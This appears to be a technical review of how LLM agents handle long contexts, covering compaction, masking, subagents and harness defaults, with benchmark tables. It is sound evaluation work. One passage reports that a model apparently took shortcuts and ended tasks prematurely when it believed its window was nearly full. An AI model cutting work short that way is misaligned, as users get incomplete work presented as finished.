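LOCA-bench keeps the instructions fixed but varies the amount of work. Errors add up over courses just as they do over calls. An agent that handles each course correctly 99% of the time would succeed 82% of the time with 20 courses and 13% of the time with 200. A decline as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's could therefore occur without context degradation. Calling tools from code doesn't show whether accumulated errors or context degradation caused the decline, because a program avoids both. It treats the 200th course exactly like the first and keeps the data out of the context.

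Some models also lost text because the harness kept only the most recent part of any history that exceeded the model's window. This may have cut off the task instructions as well as early results. At the 128,000 size, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, and DeepSeek-V3.2's averaged 191,000 with a window of 130,000. Their scores at the larger sizes therefore reflect both degradation and truncation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 33 and 43 points between 8,000 and 128,000, but truncation explains little of their decline because their average runs at 128,000 were far shorter than their windows.

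The tasks also differ from repository work. A bug fix usually depends on a few files, which the agent can find by searching, and tests often reveal mistakes while the agent can still correct them. The closest equivalent in programming is a migration that has to update every use of an old function, where an agent that stops after the first page of search results would fail in the same way.

### Later models on the same tasks

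The models in the table are about a year old, and newer ones do much better. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) lists MiniMax M3 at 49.3% at the 256,000 size in the same kind of simple loop, compared with 5.3% for its predecessor, MiniMax-M2.1. Part of the gain may come from M3's million-token window, which avoids the truncation.

Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, also tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with four ways of handling the history:

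| Method | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Removing old history, with a tool to recall it | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Calling tools from code | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll: calling tools from code, with a searchable log of the history | 89.3% | 86.7% |

The environments were the same in all four rows. Doubling their size lowered scores by 21 points when tool results passed through the context and by three or four points when code handled them. So the model could do the larger tasks, and the 21-point drop came from working through the data as text. The cause could have been the length of that text, handling items one at a time, or details lost in compaction. Each task ran only once per method, but a gap of about 20 points is unlikely to be chance.

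Scroll helped other models less consistently. From 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, Qwen3.7-Max's score fell from 78.7% to 60.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 69.3% to 58.7%, while GLM-5.2 lost only four points. The earlier results that Lin and colleagues list for OpenAI and Anthropic include no models newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Search agents that give up

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web or a collection of documents. They ran GLM-4.7, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5 on three sets of questions, five times each, with a limit of 100 turns. A language model classified how each run ended and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300.

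In 45–58% of runs on BrowseComp, where the agents scored lowest, the agent gave up or offered a wrong answer that it called uncertain. Only 8–12% ended with a confident wrong answer, and no run hit a limit before answering. Giving up and uncertain wrong answers became more common as runs got longer.

This pattern alone doesn't show that length caused the harm. An agent that searches for a long time and then gives up may have been given a question it can't answer. Xia and colleagues therefore removed parts of the history as the agent worked, keeping the latest three turns complete. Removing older tool results lengthened Qwen3.5's average BrowseComp run from 22 turns to 41 but shrank its context from 58,000 tokens to 21,000. Removing older reasoning instead increased both the context and the number of turns. In both cases, the agents gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers less often overall,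 so the history's contents must matter as well as its length. Runs that ended in one of these two ways also contained more repeated failures, so a record of failed searches may encourage the agent to stop.

Removing all the older history almost eliminated these endings, but many runs then never finished. The team also tested seven less drastic remedies on two of the models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sets of questions.

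| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Compaction at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Compaction every ten turns | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Compaction when the agent seems stuck | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Dropping all but the last tool result at a set length | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keeping tool results from the latest three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| The same, plus compaction at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
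| Subagents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Every method scored 5 to 10 points higher than keeping the full history. The agents also made more tool calls with these methods. Qwen3.5 made 41 to 58 per BrowseComp question, compared with 22 with the full history. Part of the improvement probably came just from searching longer.

Earlier compaction made little difference to accuracy. Compacting Qwen3.5's history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000 changed its accuracy on BrowseComp from 46.6% to 45.0%. The share of runs in which the model gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer fell from 20.2% to 2.4%, but the share with no answer rose from 16.0% to 38.0%.

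### Steps, length and content

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents get worse because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. In most of the experiments, nine models carried out 2 to 32 simple operations, such as updating account balances. They received the operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. As the number of operations grew, success rates fell about equally fast with the full history and the single prompt, and faster with the shortened history.

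The experiment is a poor test of context degradation because a few dozen short instructions make a short context. The shortened version also removed some of the model's own earlier work, so its steeper decline may reflect lost information. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are also hard to follow. They start from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and predict 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

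Chung and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the same web task with a longer history. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, success fell from 40–50% to under 10%, even though the information the agent needed was still in the context. This is stronger evidence that a long history can harm performance, because the task didn't change.

Other work suggests that performance depends on what the history contains. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs than in other contexts of the same length. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), agents filling in expense forms in Microsoft's business software did better with only their last five tool calls than with the full history. The suggested reason is that old results describe the form before later changes, much like outdated copies of source files.

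### Coding agents on a series of bugs

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on coding because it separates the effects of difficulty, earlier mistakes and history. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 series of related bugs from Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. Each agent worked under three conditions, and the table shows GPT-5.5's success rate on series of three.

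| Code and history at the start of each bug | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes, new history | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes, new history | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes, history carried over | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

Success rose along the series when the earlier fixes were correct, so the later bugs were not harder. It fell when the agent had to build on its own work, which often lacked changes that a later bug depended on. Carrying the history over helped GPT-5.5 but made almost no difference on average. Across all seven models and all bugs, the success rate was 36.5% with a new history and 36.9% with the old one. The decline in the last row came mainly from the code, not the growing history.

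These averages include versions of the agent that used summaries or an editing subagent. In the version that kept everything word for word, the seven models averaged 40.8% with a new history and 39.5% with the old one. Claude Opus 4.5, which has the smallest window of the seven, dropped the most, by 5.5 points, though with 304 bugs that could be chance. If these runs were as long as Shum and colleagues' SWE-bench runs, an agent would start the third bug with roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of old history. The study therefore provides little evidence about histories of several hundred thousand tokens.

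Tests on single bugs also show little harm. With a large window, Lewis's agent did about as well with its full history as with a shortened one. But a coding agent's history contains a lot of clutter. *StateTape* (2026) examined 403 moments when Claude Code was about to make an edit. It estimates that 73.4% of the tokens in the context were unneeded and that 58.5% of the tokens the agent needed were missing. Unneeded tokens made up a larger share of the problem with every edit, but these figures don't measure how many errors the clutter caused.

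### Wrapping up early

An agent may also change its behaviour when it estimates that the window is nearly full. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). According to fischerafael's summary of the report in *The model that learned to worry*, the model took shortcuts and ended tasks too soon when it estimated that it was near the limit. It gave precise estimates of how many tokens it had left, but they were consistently too low. Cognition responded by enabling the model's million-token window, which moved the perceived limit much further away.

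This is one company's observation of one model, without a failure rate, and early stopping can have other causes. For example, Gemini 3 Flash stopped reading too soon in LOCA-bench although its average run filled less than a tenth of its window. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* describes Cognition trusting the newer Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. This suggests progress, but Anthropic sells the model.

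Xu and colleagues tested how well models estimate the size of their context. When the agent first set old text aside during a LOCA-bench run, they asked the model how long its history was. The typical estimate was off by 43–48% for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, and by 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Telling a model its remaining budget

A harness can correct these estimates by stating the remaining budget after each tool call. In LOCA-bench, this had mixed effects. Gemini 3 Flash solved 25 of the 75 tasks instead of 16. GPT-5.2 solved only two more, while its average run grew from 141,000 tokens to 617,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved three instead of eight, and its runs became shorter, which may mean that it rushed once it saw the limit.

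VISTA, a harness by Xu and colleagues, shows the model a dashboard with the remaining budget and the size and age of each block of text in the context. The model can move a block to storage and read it back later. On LOCA-bench at the 128,000-token size, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 of 75 tasks with the dashboard and 28 without it. It could store and retrieve text in both cases. The dashboard also raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, from 50.0% to 58.0%.

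Over the 75 LOCA-bench tasks, the model stored text less often with the dashboard (69 times, compared with 255 without it) and retrieved it more often (105 times, compared with 57). The dashboard shows block sizes and ages as well as the budget, so these gains can't be credited to the budget alone.

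## Can an agent manage with a smaller context?

When the harness shortened the history, Fan and colleagues' agents solved almost as many SWE-bench tasks with a 64,000-token window as with a 128,000-token window. All four policies masked or summarised the history at a fixed point. Other studies vary what the harness removes, when, and whether the harness or the model decides.

### Masking against summaries

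Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking and summaries on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using SWE-agent.

Under the masking rule, the harness replaces every tool result more than ten turns old with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." It keeps all the model's reasoning and tool calls, so the context still grows, but more slowly.

Under the summary rule, the harness waits until 31 unsummarised turns have built up, then sends the oldest 21 and the previous summary to a summarising model. It keeps the latest ten turns word for word. The summary has headings for the user's requirements, finished and pending work, file paths and function signatures, failing tests, and changes to the code. This limits the size of the context, but the model summarises details from early turns again each time.

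The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
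| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |

In four of the five rows, the differences in tasks solved are small enough to be chance. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which solved 20 fewer tasks with masking and 45 fewer with summaries. This matters because most current coding agents think between calls. But the study has only one thinking model with long runs, because the median run of the other, Qwen3-32B, lasted only 15 turns and ended before the first summary was due. The newer thinking models in the experiments below mostly did not do worse with a shortened history.

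Summaries also made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 44 turns with masking, 50 with the full history and 52 with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures the signs that an agent is stuck, so the agent keeps going. When they also asked the summarising model to criticise the agent's progress, runs became even longer and the agent did not solve more tasks.

A ten-turn window doesn't suit every harness. On 50 tasks in OpenHands, masking with the same window did much worse, and it matched summaries only when the harness kept the latest 58 results. This is probably because SWE-agent deletes failed edits with syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands hold less useful text.

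The two methods can also work together. In one version, the harness masked old results and summarised only after 43 older turns had built up, giving the summarising model the original text. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 480B, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Its solve rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the full history, a difference of about one task. When the harness summarised after 21 turns instead, the combination was no longer cheaper because it rewrote the cached history too often.

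### Old results and lost progress on expense forms

*Less Context, Better Agents* tests a similar idea on office work. GPT-5 entered 50 hotel receipts into Microsoft's business software, five times each. Each receipt had 4 to 23 lines, and an attempt counted as complete only if the amount left to allocate was zero. With the full history, the agent completed 71.0% of the attempts. When the harness kept only the last five tool calls and their results, the agent completed 79.0% and used 64% fewer tokens. When the harness also added a short summary of recently dropped steps, the agent completed 91.6% and used almost as few tokens.

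The failures show what each change did.

| Cause of failure, out of 250 attempts | Full history | Last five calls | Last five calls and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an outdated form | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Stopping too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Everything else | 30 | 29 | 14 |

Dropping old results removed the outdated copies of the form, but it also removed the agent's record of how much it had done. The summary restored that record and took up little context. Both problems occur in coding too, where an agent may copy a line it has since changed or forget which files it still has to update.

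The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to coding agents, however. The expense software returns the whole current form after each step, so the latest result usually contains what the agent needs next. A coding agent's latest result may be a test log, while the function it has to edit is in a file it read twenty calls ago. *Less Context, Better Agents* covers only expense work. Even there, the summary added only 2.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

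### Compaction that only deletes

A summary can be wrong in ways that the agent doesn't notice. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, argue that the risk is greatest when a summary is mostly right, because the model then treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the files. (The swapped arguments in the currency example are an error of this kind.) Their method never rewrites anything:

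1. The harness leaves the history alone until it reaches a set limit, so the cache stays valid until then.
2. It keeps the system prompt, the task and the last few turns in full.
3. From older turns, it keeps tool results of up to 500 characters, the first 300 characters of each piece of reasoning, and a short form of each tool call, such as the tool's name and the file path.
4. It deletes longer results and the text of files that the agent wrote, since the agent can read these again from disk.
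5. At the next compaction, it throws away everything that the previous one kept and applies the same rules to the turns since then.

The last step means that the harness never compacts the output of an earlier compaction, and that a decision from early in the run disappears after the second compaction unless the agent has restated it or its effect is visible in the code. However, the remaining text is exact, and the method needs no extra model call.

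Nguyen and colleagues tested the method mainly on coding and command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of tasks with its full history, at $0.40 per task. The table shows the results with smaller limits.

| Limit on the context | Deletion only | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 61.4%, $0.24 | 58.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 61.4%, $0.19 | 55.5%, $0.26 |
| 8,000 tokens | 50.0%, $0.25 | 43.0%, $0.60 |

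At 16,000 tokens, deletion halved the cost. Its two-point lead over the full history is within the variation between runs, but its lead over summaries at the two smaller limits is harder to attribute to chance. At 8,000 tokens, summaries cost more than keeping the full history.

How much a smaller context saves depends on the harness and the task. On SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness, a 32,000-token limit lowered Kimi K2.6's cost only from $0.19 to $0.18, and the share of tasks it solved fell from 73.9% to 73.3%. At 8,000 tokens, it solved 67.6%. In OpenHands, the 32,000-token limit lowered the cost from $0.57 to $0.42, and the share of tasks solved fell from 71.3% to 70.2%.

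Cheaper runs can also make more attempts affordable. Three Kimi K2.6 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, with a 16,000-token limit, cost 1.9 times as much as one attempt with the full history. A small trained classifier chose one of the three, and its choices solved 69.7% of tasks. Three attempts with the full history cost three times as much as one and solved 64.0%.

### Runs of more than a million tokens

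In KernelBench, an agent tries to write fast code for graphics processors. It can keep improving its solution, so a single run can pass a million tokens. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the model's 256,000-token window before the limit of 200 steps, and half had ended by about step 99. Over 50 problems, the resulting code ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. With deletion at 128,000 tokens, the code ran 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400.

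Most of this gain comes from the agent being able to continue, so it doesn't show that a short history makes each step better. The shorter context also made each step cheaper. For the same total spending, the compacting agent reached 2.02, compared with 1.30 for the agent with the full history.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared four ways of shortening the history, all with Kimi K2.7. The context limit was 16,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 128,000 on KernelBench, where the agent had 400 steps.

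| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task | KernelBench speed-up | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest turns | 72.8% | $0.26 | 2.86 | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 70.3% | $0.18 | 3.47 | $8.10 |
| Masking, then summaries | 71.0% | $0.20 | 3.33 | $12.84 |
| Deletion only | 71.3% | $0.19 | 3.58 | $8.32 |

Dropping the oldest turns was by far the most expensive method on the long runs because it repeatedly breaks the cache. On KernelBench, deletion and summaries differed by only 3% in both speed and cost. The evidence that exact excerpts beat summaries therefore comes mostly from Terminal-Bench with very small context limits. Either deletion or summaries can keep an agent working through a run several times longer than its context window.

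### Learned compression

Masking, summaries and deletion leave ordinary text in the context. Another approach is to train a model to turn a long text into a smaller number of vectors (lists of numbers), which a second model reads in place of the text. Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents*, with a design called the in-context autoencoder that uses two copies of Qwen3-8B. They trained the first copy to produce one vector for every four tokens and left the second copy, which acts as the agent, unchanged. The first copy compresses only tool results longer than 256 tokens. The agent's own actions and the system prompt stay as text.

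The team compared this set-up with the plain model and with a version of the model that they fine-tuned on the task without compression.

| Test | Plain model | Fine-tuned, no compression | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a paragraph, exact match | 54% | 70% | 67% |
| Finding a function in 8,192 tokens of code | 65% | 85% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved out of 500 | 19 | 86 | 7 |

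Compression did at least as well as the plain model on the two tests that need a single answer, but it solved 12 fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is less fair, because that model learned from successful agent runs, while the copy that acted in the compressed version did not. Compression let runs last longer, an average of 113 steps instead of 81, but the extra steps didn't help.

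One of the two causes Gelvan and colleagues propose is that small errors add up. When the model reconstructed compressed text, it sometimes changed file paths or web addresses, for example by inserting an extra folder name. Such an error spoils one answer in a single-step test, but in an agent's run it can cause a failed command and then more wrong steps.

The other possible explanation is how the compressor was trained. Each training step adjusts only how it handles the latest tool result, based only on the agent's next action. The compressor therefore receives no penalty for dropping a function signature that the agent will need twenty calls later. Training over whole runs would address this but requires far more computation. The team tested neither explanation directly, and an 8-billion-parameter model solves few of these tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about learned compression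 in stronger models.

### Room to think in a small window

People who run models on their own hardware often have context windows of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. VG and PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, tested a compaction system made by their own company, Bud Ecosystem, for windows of this size. When the context passes a threshold, the system starts writing a summary in the background and uses it from the next turn on. It checks the file paths, names, error lines and numbers in the summary against the original text and removes any that the model invented.

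The main experiment used Qwen3.8-27B with thinking enabled and a context window of 49,429 tokens. The system set aside 4,608 tokens, mostly for the reply, and started compacting the context when it reached half of the rest, or 22,410 tokens. The agent attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with compaction and twice without.

In the 102 pairs of attempts in which at least one context passed the compaction threshold, the agent solved 42 tasks with compaction disabled and 54 with it enabled. In the 98 shorter pairs, where compaction never ran, it solved 44 with compaction disabled and 45 with it enabled. The gain on long attempts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and it was not significant in the 40 tasks that VG and PS added to check the first result.

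Without compaction, the history filled the window in only two of the 200 attempts, while 102 ended because the model used up the remaining space in one long stretch of thinking. The typical context at the last successful turn was 17,800 tokens. A shorter history helped mainly by leaving more room for thinking, so a harness that waits until the window is nearly full may compact too late. In a follow-up with a slightly larger window and 50 attempts per setting, the agent solved 18 tasks without compaction, 16 with compaction at 48,000 tokens, which ran in only four attempts, and 21 with compaction at 24,000 tokens. These differences are small, but they fit the explanation.

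Compaction also takes time. The median summary took 161 seconds, because the same slow thinking model wrote it. With a limit of 45 minutes or 60 turns, compaction no longer helped, and the agent succeeded in 59 of 120 attempts with it and 63 without.

Much smaller models may not need compaction for coding. Qwen3-8B submitted its work after about ten turns, with a context of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, and solved at most two of 50 attempts in any setting. VG and PS therefore tested small models on questions about recorded sessions, which measure whether facts survive compaction but not whether an agent can finish a task. A 1.2-billion-parameter model answered 17.6% of these questions from a 32,000-token history and 33.5% from a version compacted to 16,000 tokens. A 9-billion-parameter model answered 54.4% from a 64,000-token history and 57.7% from 32,000 compacted tokens, a difference that could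 be due to chance.

### Letting the model edit its own context

A fixed threshold can go off in the middle of a bug fix, when the agent still needs the files it has just read. The model may know better when a piece of work is finished. Busch and colleagues, whose comparison of 200,000- and million-token windows appears above, built a harness called CTXAgent that leaves this decision to the model. It has two tools:

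- One replaces a finished stretch of work with a summary that the model writes as part of the tool call, so there is no separate summarising call. The harness keeps the original results in an archive that the model can consult.
- The other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes.

The system prompt explains that every rewrite breaks the cache, that the first tool is for the end of a task, and that the user's facts and standing instructions must be kept. The harness sometimes reminds the model to review its context but doesn't force it to.

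Seven models worked through the three sessions from that comparison, with and without the two tools. The table shows the number of steps solved in the scientific problems, which were the only hard part.

| Model | Cost per session, with tools | Without | Steps solved of 80, with tools | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.80 | $8.37 | 77 | 80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.03 | $7.30 | 71 | 72 |
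| GPT-6 Astra | $31.61 | $60.39 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $19.46 | $19.14 | 70 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.50 | $5.37 | 65 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2.71 | $2.72 | 50 | 49 |
| Muse Wonder | $17.16 | $14.35 | 53 | 56 |

Claude Opus 5.5 used the tools best. It compacted three or four times per session, always between jobs, and its context never passed 80,000 tokens, compared with up to 244,000 without the tools. Sonnet compacted in only one of three sessions. Haiku and Muse Wonder never compacted and only replaced single results, which broke the cache without shortening the context much.

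Prices partly explain the pattern. Fable and Astra both kept their contexts fairly small, but cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input for Astra and only a fortieth as much for Fable. Keeping old text in Fable's context is so cheap that removing it saved no money.

Five of the models also attempted harder sessions that included tasks from SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Opus solved 39 of 51 graded items with the tools and 35 without them. Sol solved 37 with the tools, at less than half the cost, and 34 without them. Fable solved 31 with the tools and 35 without them. Each setting had three sessions, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

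With Opus, CTXAgent cost 34% less than Claude Code at a 200,000-token window on the easier sessions and solved about as much. With Sol, it cost 16% more than Codex, and $26.29 against $12.14 in the 212-turn session, because Sol wrote very long summaries. Self-editing can therefore match a fixed threshold, but whether it saves money depends on the model.

Earlier open-weight models needed more help. According to Busch and colleagues, *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) found that these models did not recognise on their own when their context had degraded. Given a checklist for deciding when to compact, they performed as well as they did with summaries at fixed intervals and cost 30–70% less.

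Instructions need special care during compaction. In the CTXAgent sessions, the models kept every planted fact, and in the easier sessions most of them followed the standing rules in over 99% of replies. But Busch and colleagues cite *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which found that side constraints, such as a rule the user mentions once, survived compaction only about 17% of the time. The CTXAgent prompt includes an instruction to preserve such rules, which may explain part of the difference.

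### Notes in files

An agent can also move information out of the context before the harness removes anything. In its essay on context engineering, Anthropic describes an agent that keeps a notes file and rereads it after a compaction or a fresh start. Its main example is a Claude model that kept maps and counts over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon. Anthropic recommends notes for projects with clear milestones and compaction for work with much back-and-forth with the user. It bases this advice on experience, without a controlled comparison.

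In the LOCA-bench office tasks, notes helped two models and hurt a third. For code, *SWE Context Bench* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of notes, although it covers knowledge from earlier tasks rather than notes taken within a single run. It contains 1,100 base tasks and 376 related later tasks from 51 repositories. Agents solved the most later tasks when they received a short summary of the right earlier task. They gained little when they had to find useful material themselves, and irrelevant material sometimes made them do worse.

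Writing notes is easier for an agent than opening the right one at the right time. In Saha's run, Claude Code had four relevant notes and failed to do this. A short file that the harness always loads avoids the problem, but its text takes up space in every call.

### Subagents

A subagent saves context when it reads much more than it reports. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Finding where a project handles session timeouts is a good job for a subagent, because the answer is a few file names and a sentence or two.

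Using subagents usually increases total token use, because each one needs its own instructions and reads its own files. In an account of its research system, Anthropic says that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, while single agents use about four times as many. It also notes that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

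*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test on code. It covers three products with one model each: GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. Each product attempted 354 tasks, once with parallel subagents available and once without, making 2,124 runs in all. Each agent decided when to use subagents. The table gives the percentage of tasks fully solved with subagents available, then without.

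| Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| 150 translations of a package into another language (RepoZero) | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| 26 projects built from a written description (NL2Repo) | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |

Subagents did not help any of the three agents on single issues, and two did much worse with them. On the 26 projects built from scratch, Codex solved 15 with subagents instead of nine and Claude Code solved 17 instead of 15, but Kimi Code solved three fewer. Li and colleagues also report gains on LoopsBench, where an agent works through a series of dependent development steps. Over all the tasks, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 11.9 points to a gain of 2.3, depending on the agent, and the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times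 as many tokens.

Part of the loss came from poor time management. In one task, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological data. It wrote the shared code first and then, after 17.5 minutes, divided 22 commands among 20 subagents. It waited for all of them to finish, but 18 were still working at the deadline, so it never combined or tested the parts. The result passed 92 of 440 tests.

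Li and colleagues tested only agents that could launch many subagents at once, and they did not measure how much the subagents shortened the main context. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against splitting up a bug fix than against sending a single subagent to search the code.

### When two parts need the same files

The more the parts of a job overlap, the less context splitting it saves. Suppose a job has two parts, and each needs 30,000 tokens of source files in context.

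| Tokens of files that both parts need | One agent holds | Each of two subagents holds | Total read by the two subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 25,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Splitting the job cuts the largest context by 45% and adds 9% to the amount of text read when the overlap is small, but cuts the largest context by only 14% and adds 71% to the text read when the overlap is large. Splitting helps only if F, the most code an agent needs at one step, is much smaller for each part than for the whole job.

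Overlap also causes errors if one part changes something that the other relies on. In the invoice example, suppose one subagent adds a required date argument to `convert` in rates.py, so that each invoice uses the exchange rate from the day of the order. At the same time, another subagent fixes invoice.py and calls `convert` with the original three arguments. The two edits are in different files, so Git, the version-control system that combines them, reports no conflict. Each subagent's own tests may pass, but the combined program fails as soon as it creates an invoice in a foreign currency.

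A single agent would have had both edits in its context. The main agent can get a similar result by deciding on the new signature first and giving it to both subagents, as Kimi Code did with the shared code for seqtk. This works only if the shared part can stay fixed while the subagents run. If the second subagent finds that `convert` also has to handle refunds, the first needs that information.

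Agents working for different users face the same problem, but have no main agent to coordinate them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives an example in which one agent is asked to add a choice of fields to a function and another is asked to add compact output. Both agents put their option in the same argument position, so the combined function needs two separate parameters, which neither agent planned for.

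Messages between agents help only if the agents act on them. *CooperBench*, a 2026 benchmark for pairs of coding agents, identifies three common failures, which *AECP* (2026) summarises: an agent ignores what its partner said it would change, an agent doesn't make a change it promised, or the two never exchange a fact that both need. In early versions of *CooperBench*, many agents didn't contact each other until they had started writing code. Prompts that explained how their branches would merge moved most of their discussion to the planning stage, and requiring agents to name exact line numbers greatly reduced overlapping edits.

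*AgentRoom* (2026) tested whether a shared workspace is enough to coordinate parallel agents. Its agents edited the same files at the same time, and the software merged their changes automatically. With the same total computation, parallel agents without coordination did worse than a single agent. With only the shared workspace, they ended up with identical files but still worked at cross purposes. The gain came from having agents claim files, announce their progress and check what others were doing. A language model produced most of the quality scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

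A shared record can also prevent repeated work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, kept a log of each agent's claims and actions inside Git. The share of work that only repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. An agent can see from the log that another agent is changing rates.py, but it still has to read the new version to call `convert` correctly.

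## Where do today's coding agents set the limit?

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the context limit. Claude Code and Codex come with a limit that their makers chose, and as of December 2026 it is often far below what the model can take in.

### Windows of current models

Million-token windows date from 2024, when Google released Gemini 1.5. Many developers then hoped to put everything in the context and let the model work out what was relevant, as Breunig recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* (2026). Meta later advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but few people adopted it. The largest commercial models have stayed at about a million tokens since then, while open-weight models vary more.

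| Developer | Model | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 |
| MiniMax (open weights) | M3 | 1,000,000 |
| Alibaba (open weights) | Qwen3.6-35B | 262,144 |
| Moonshot AI (open weights) | Kimi K2.7 | 256,000 |
| Nvidia (open weights) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 131,072 |

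Several of these companies have newer models than the ones in the table.

A harness needs the correct size of a model's context window to compact in time. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, assumes a window of a million tokens for models that users connect themselves. According to the forum thread *Custom Models Set The Context Window to 1M*, a model with a window of 200,000 to 272,000 tokens therefore reaches its real limit before Cursor compacts, and the chat stalls. Claude Code assumes 200,000 tokens for a model it doesn't recognise. Unless the user enters the correct size, it compacts too early if the real window is larger and too late if it is smaller.

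### Claude Code's new default

Claude Code compacts when the context approaches a size called the auto-compact window. Users can set it anywhere from 100,000 to a million tokens, separately for each model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Model configuration* gave these defaults:

- Fable 5 and 5.1, Sonnet 5 and later, Opus 4.7 and later, and Haiku 5.5 ran with a million-token window and compacted at about 967,000 tokens.
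- Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 compacted at the 200,000 boundary, unless the user had selected their million-token versions.

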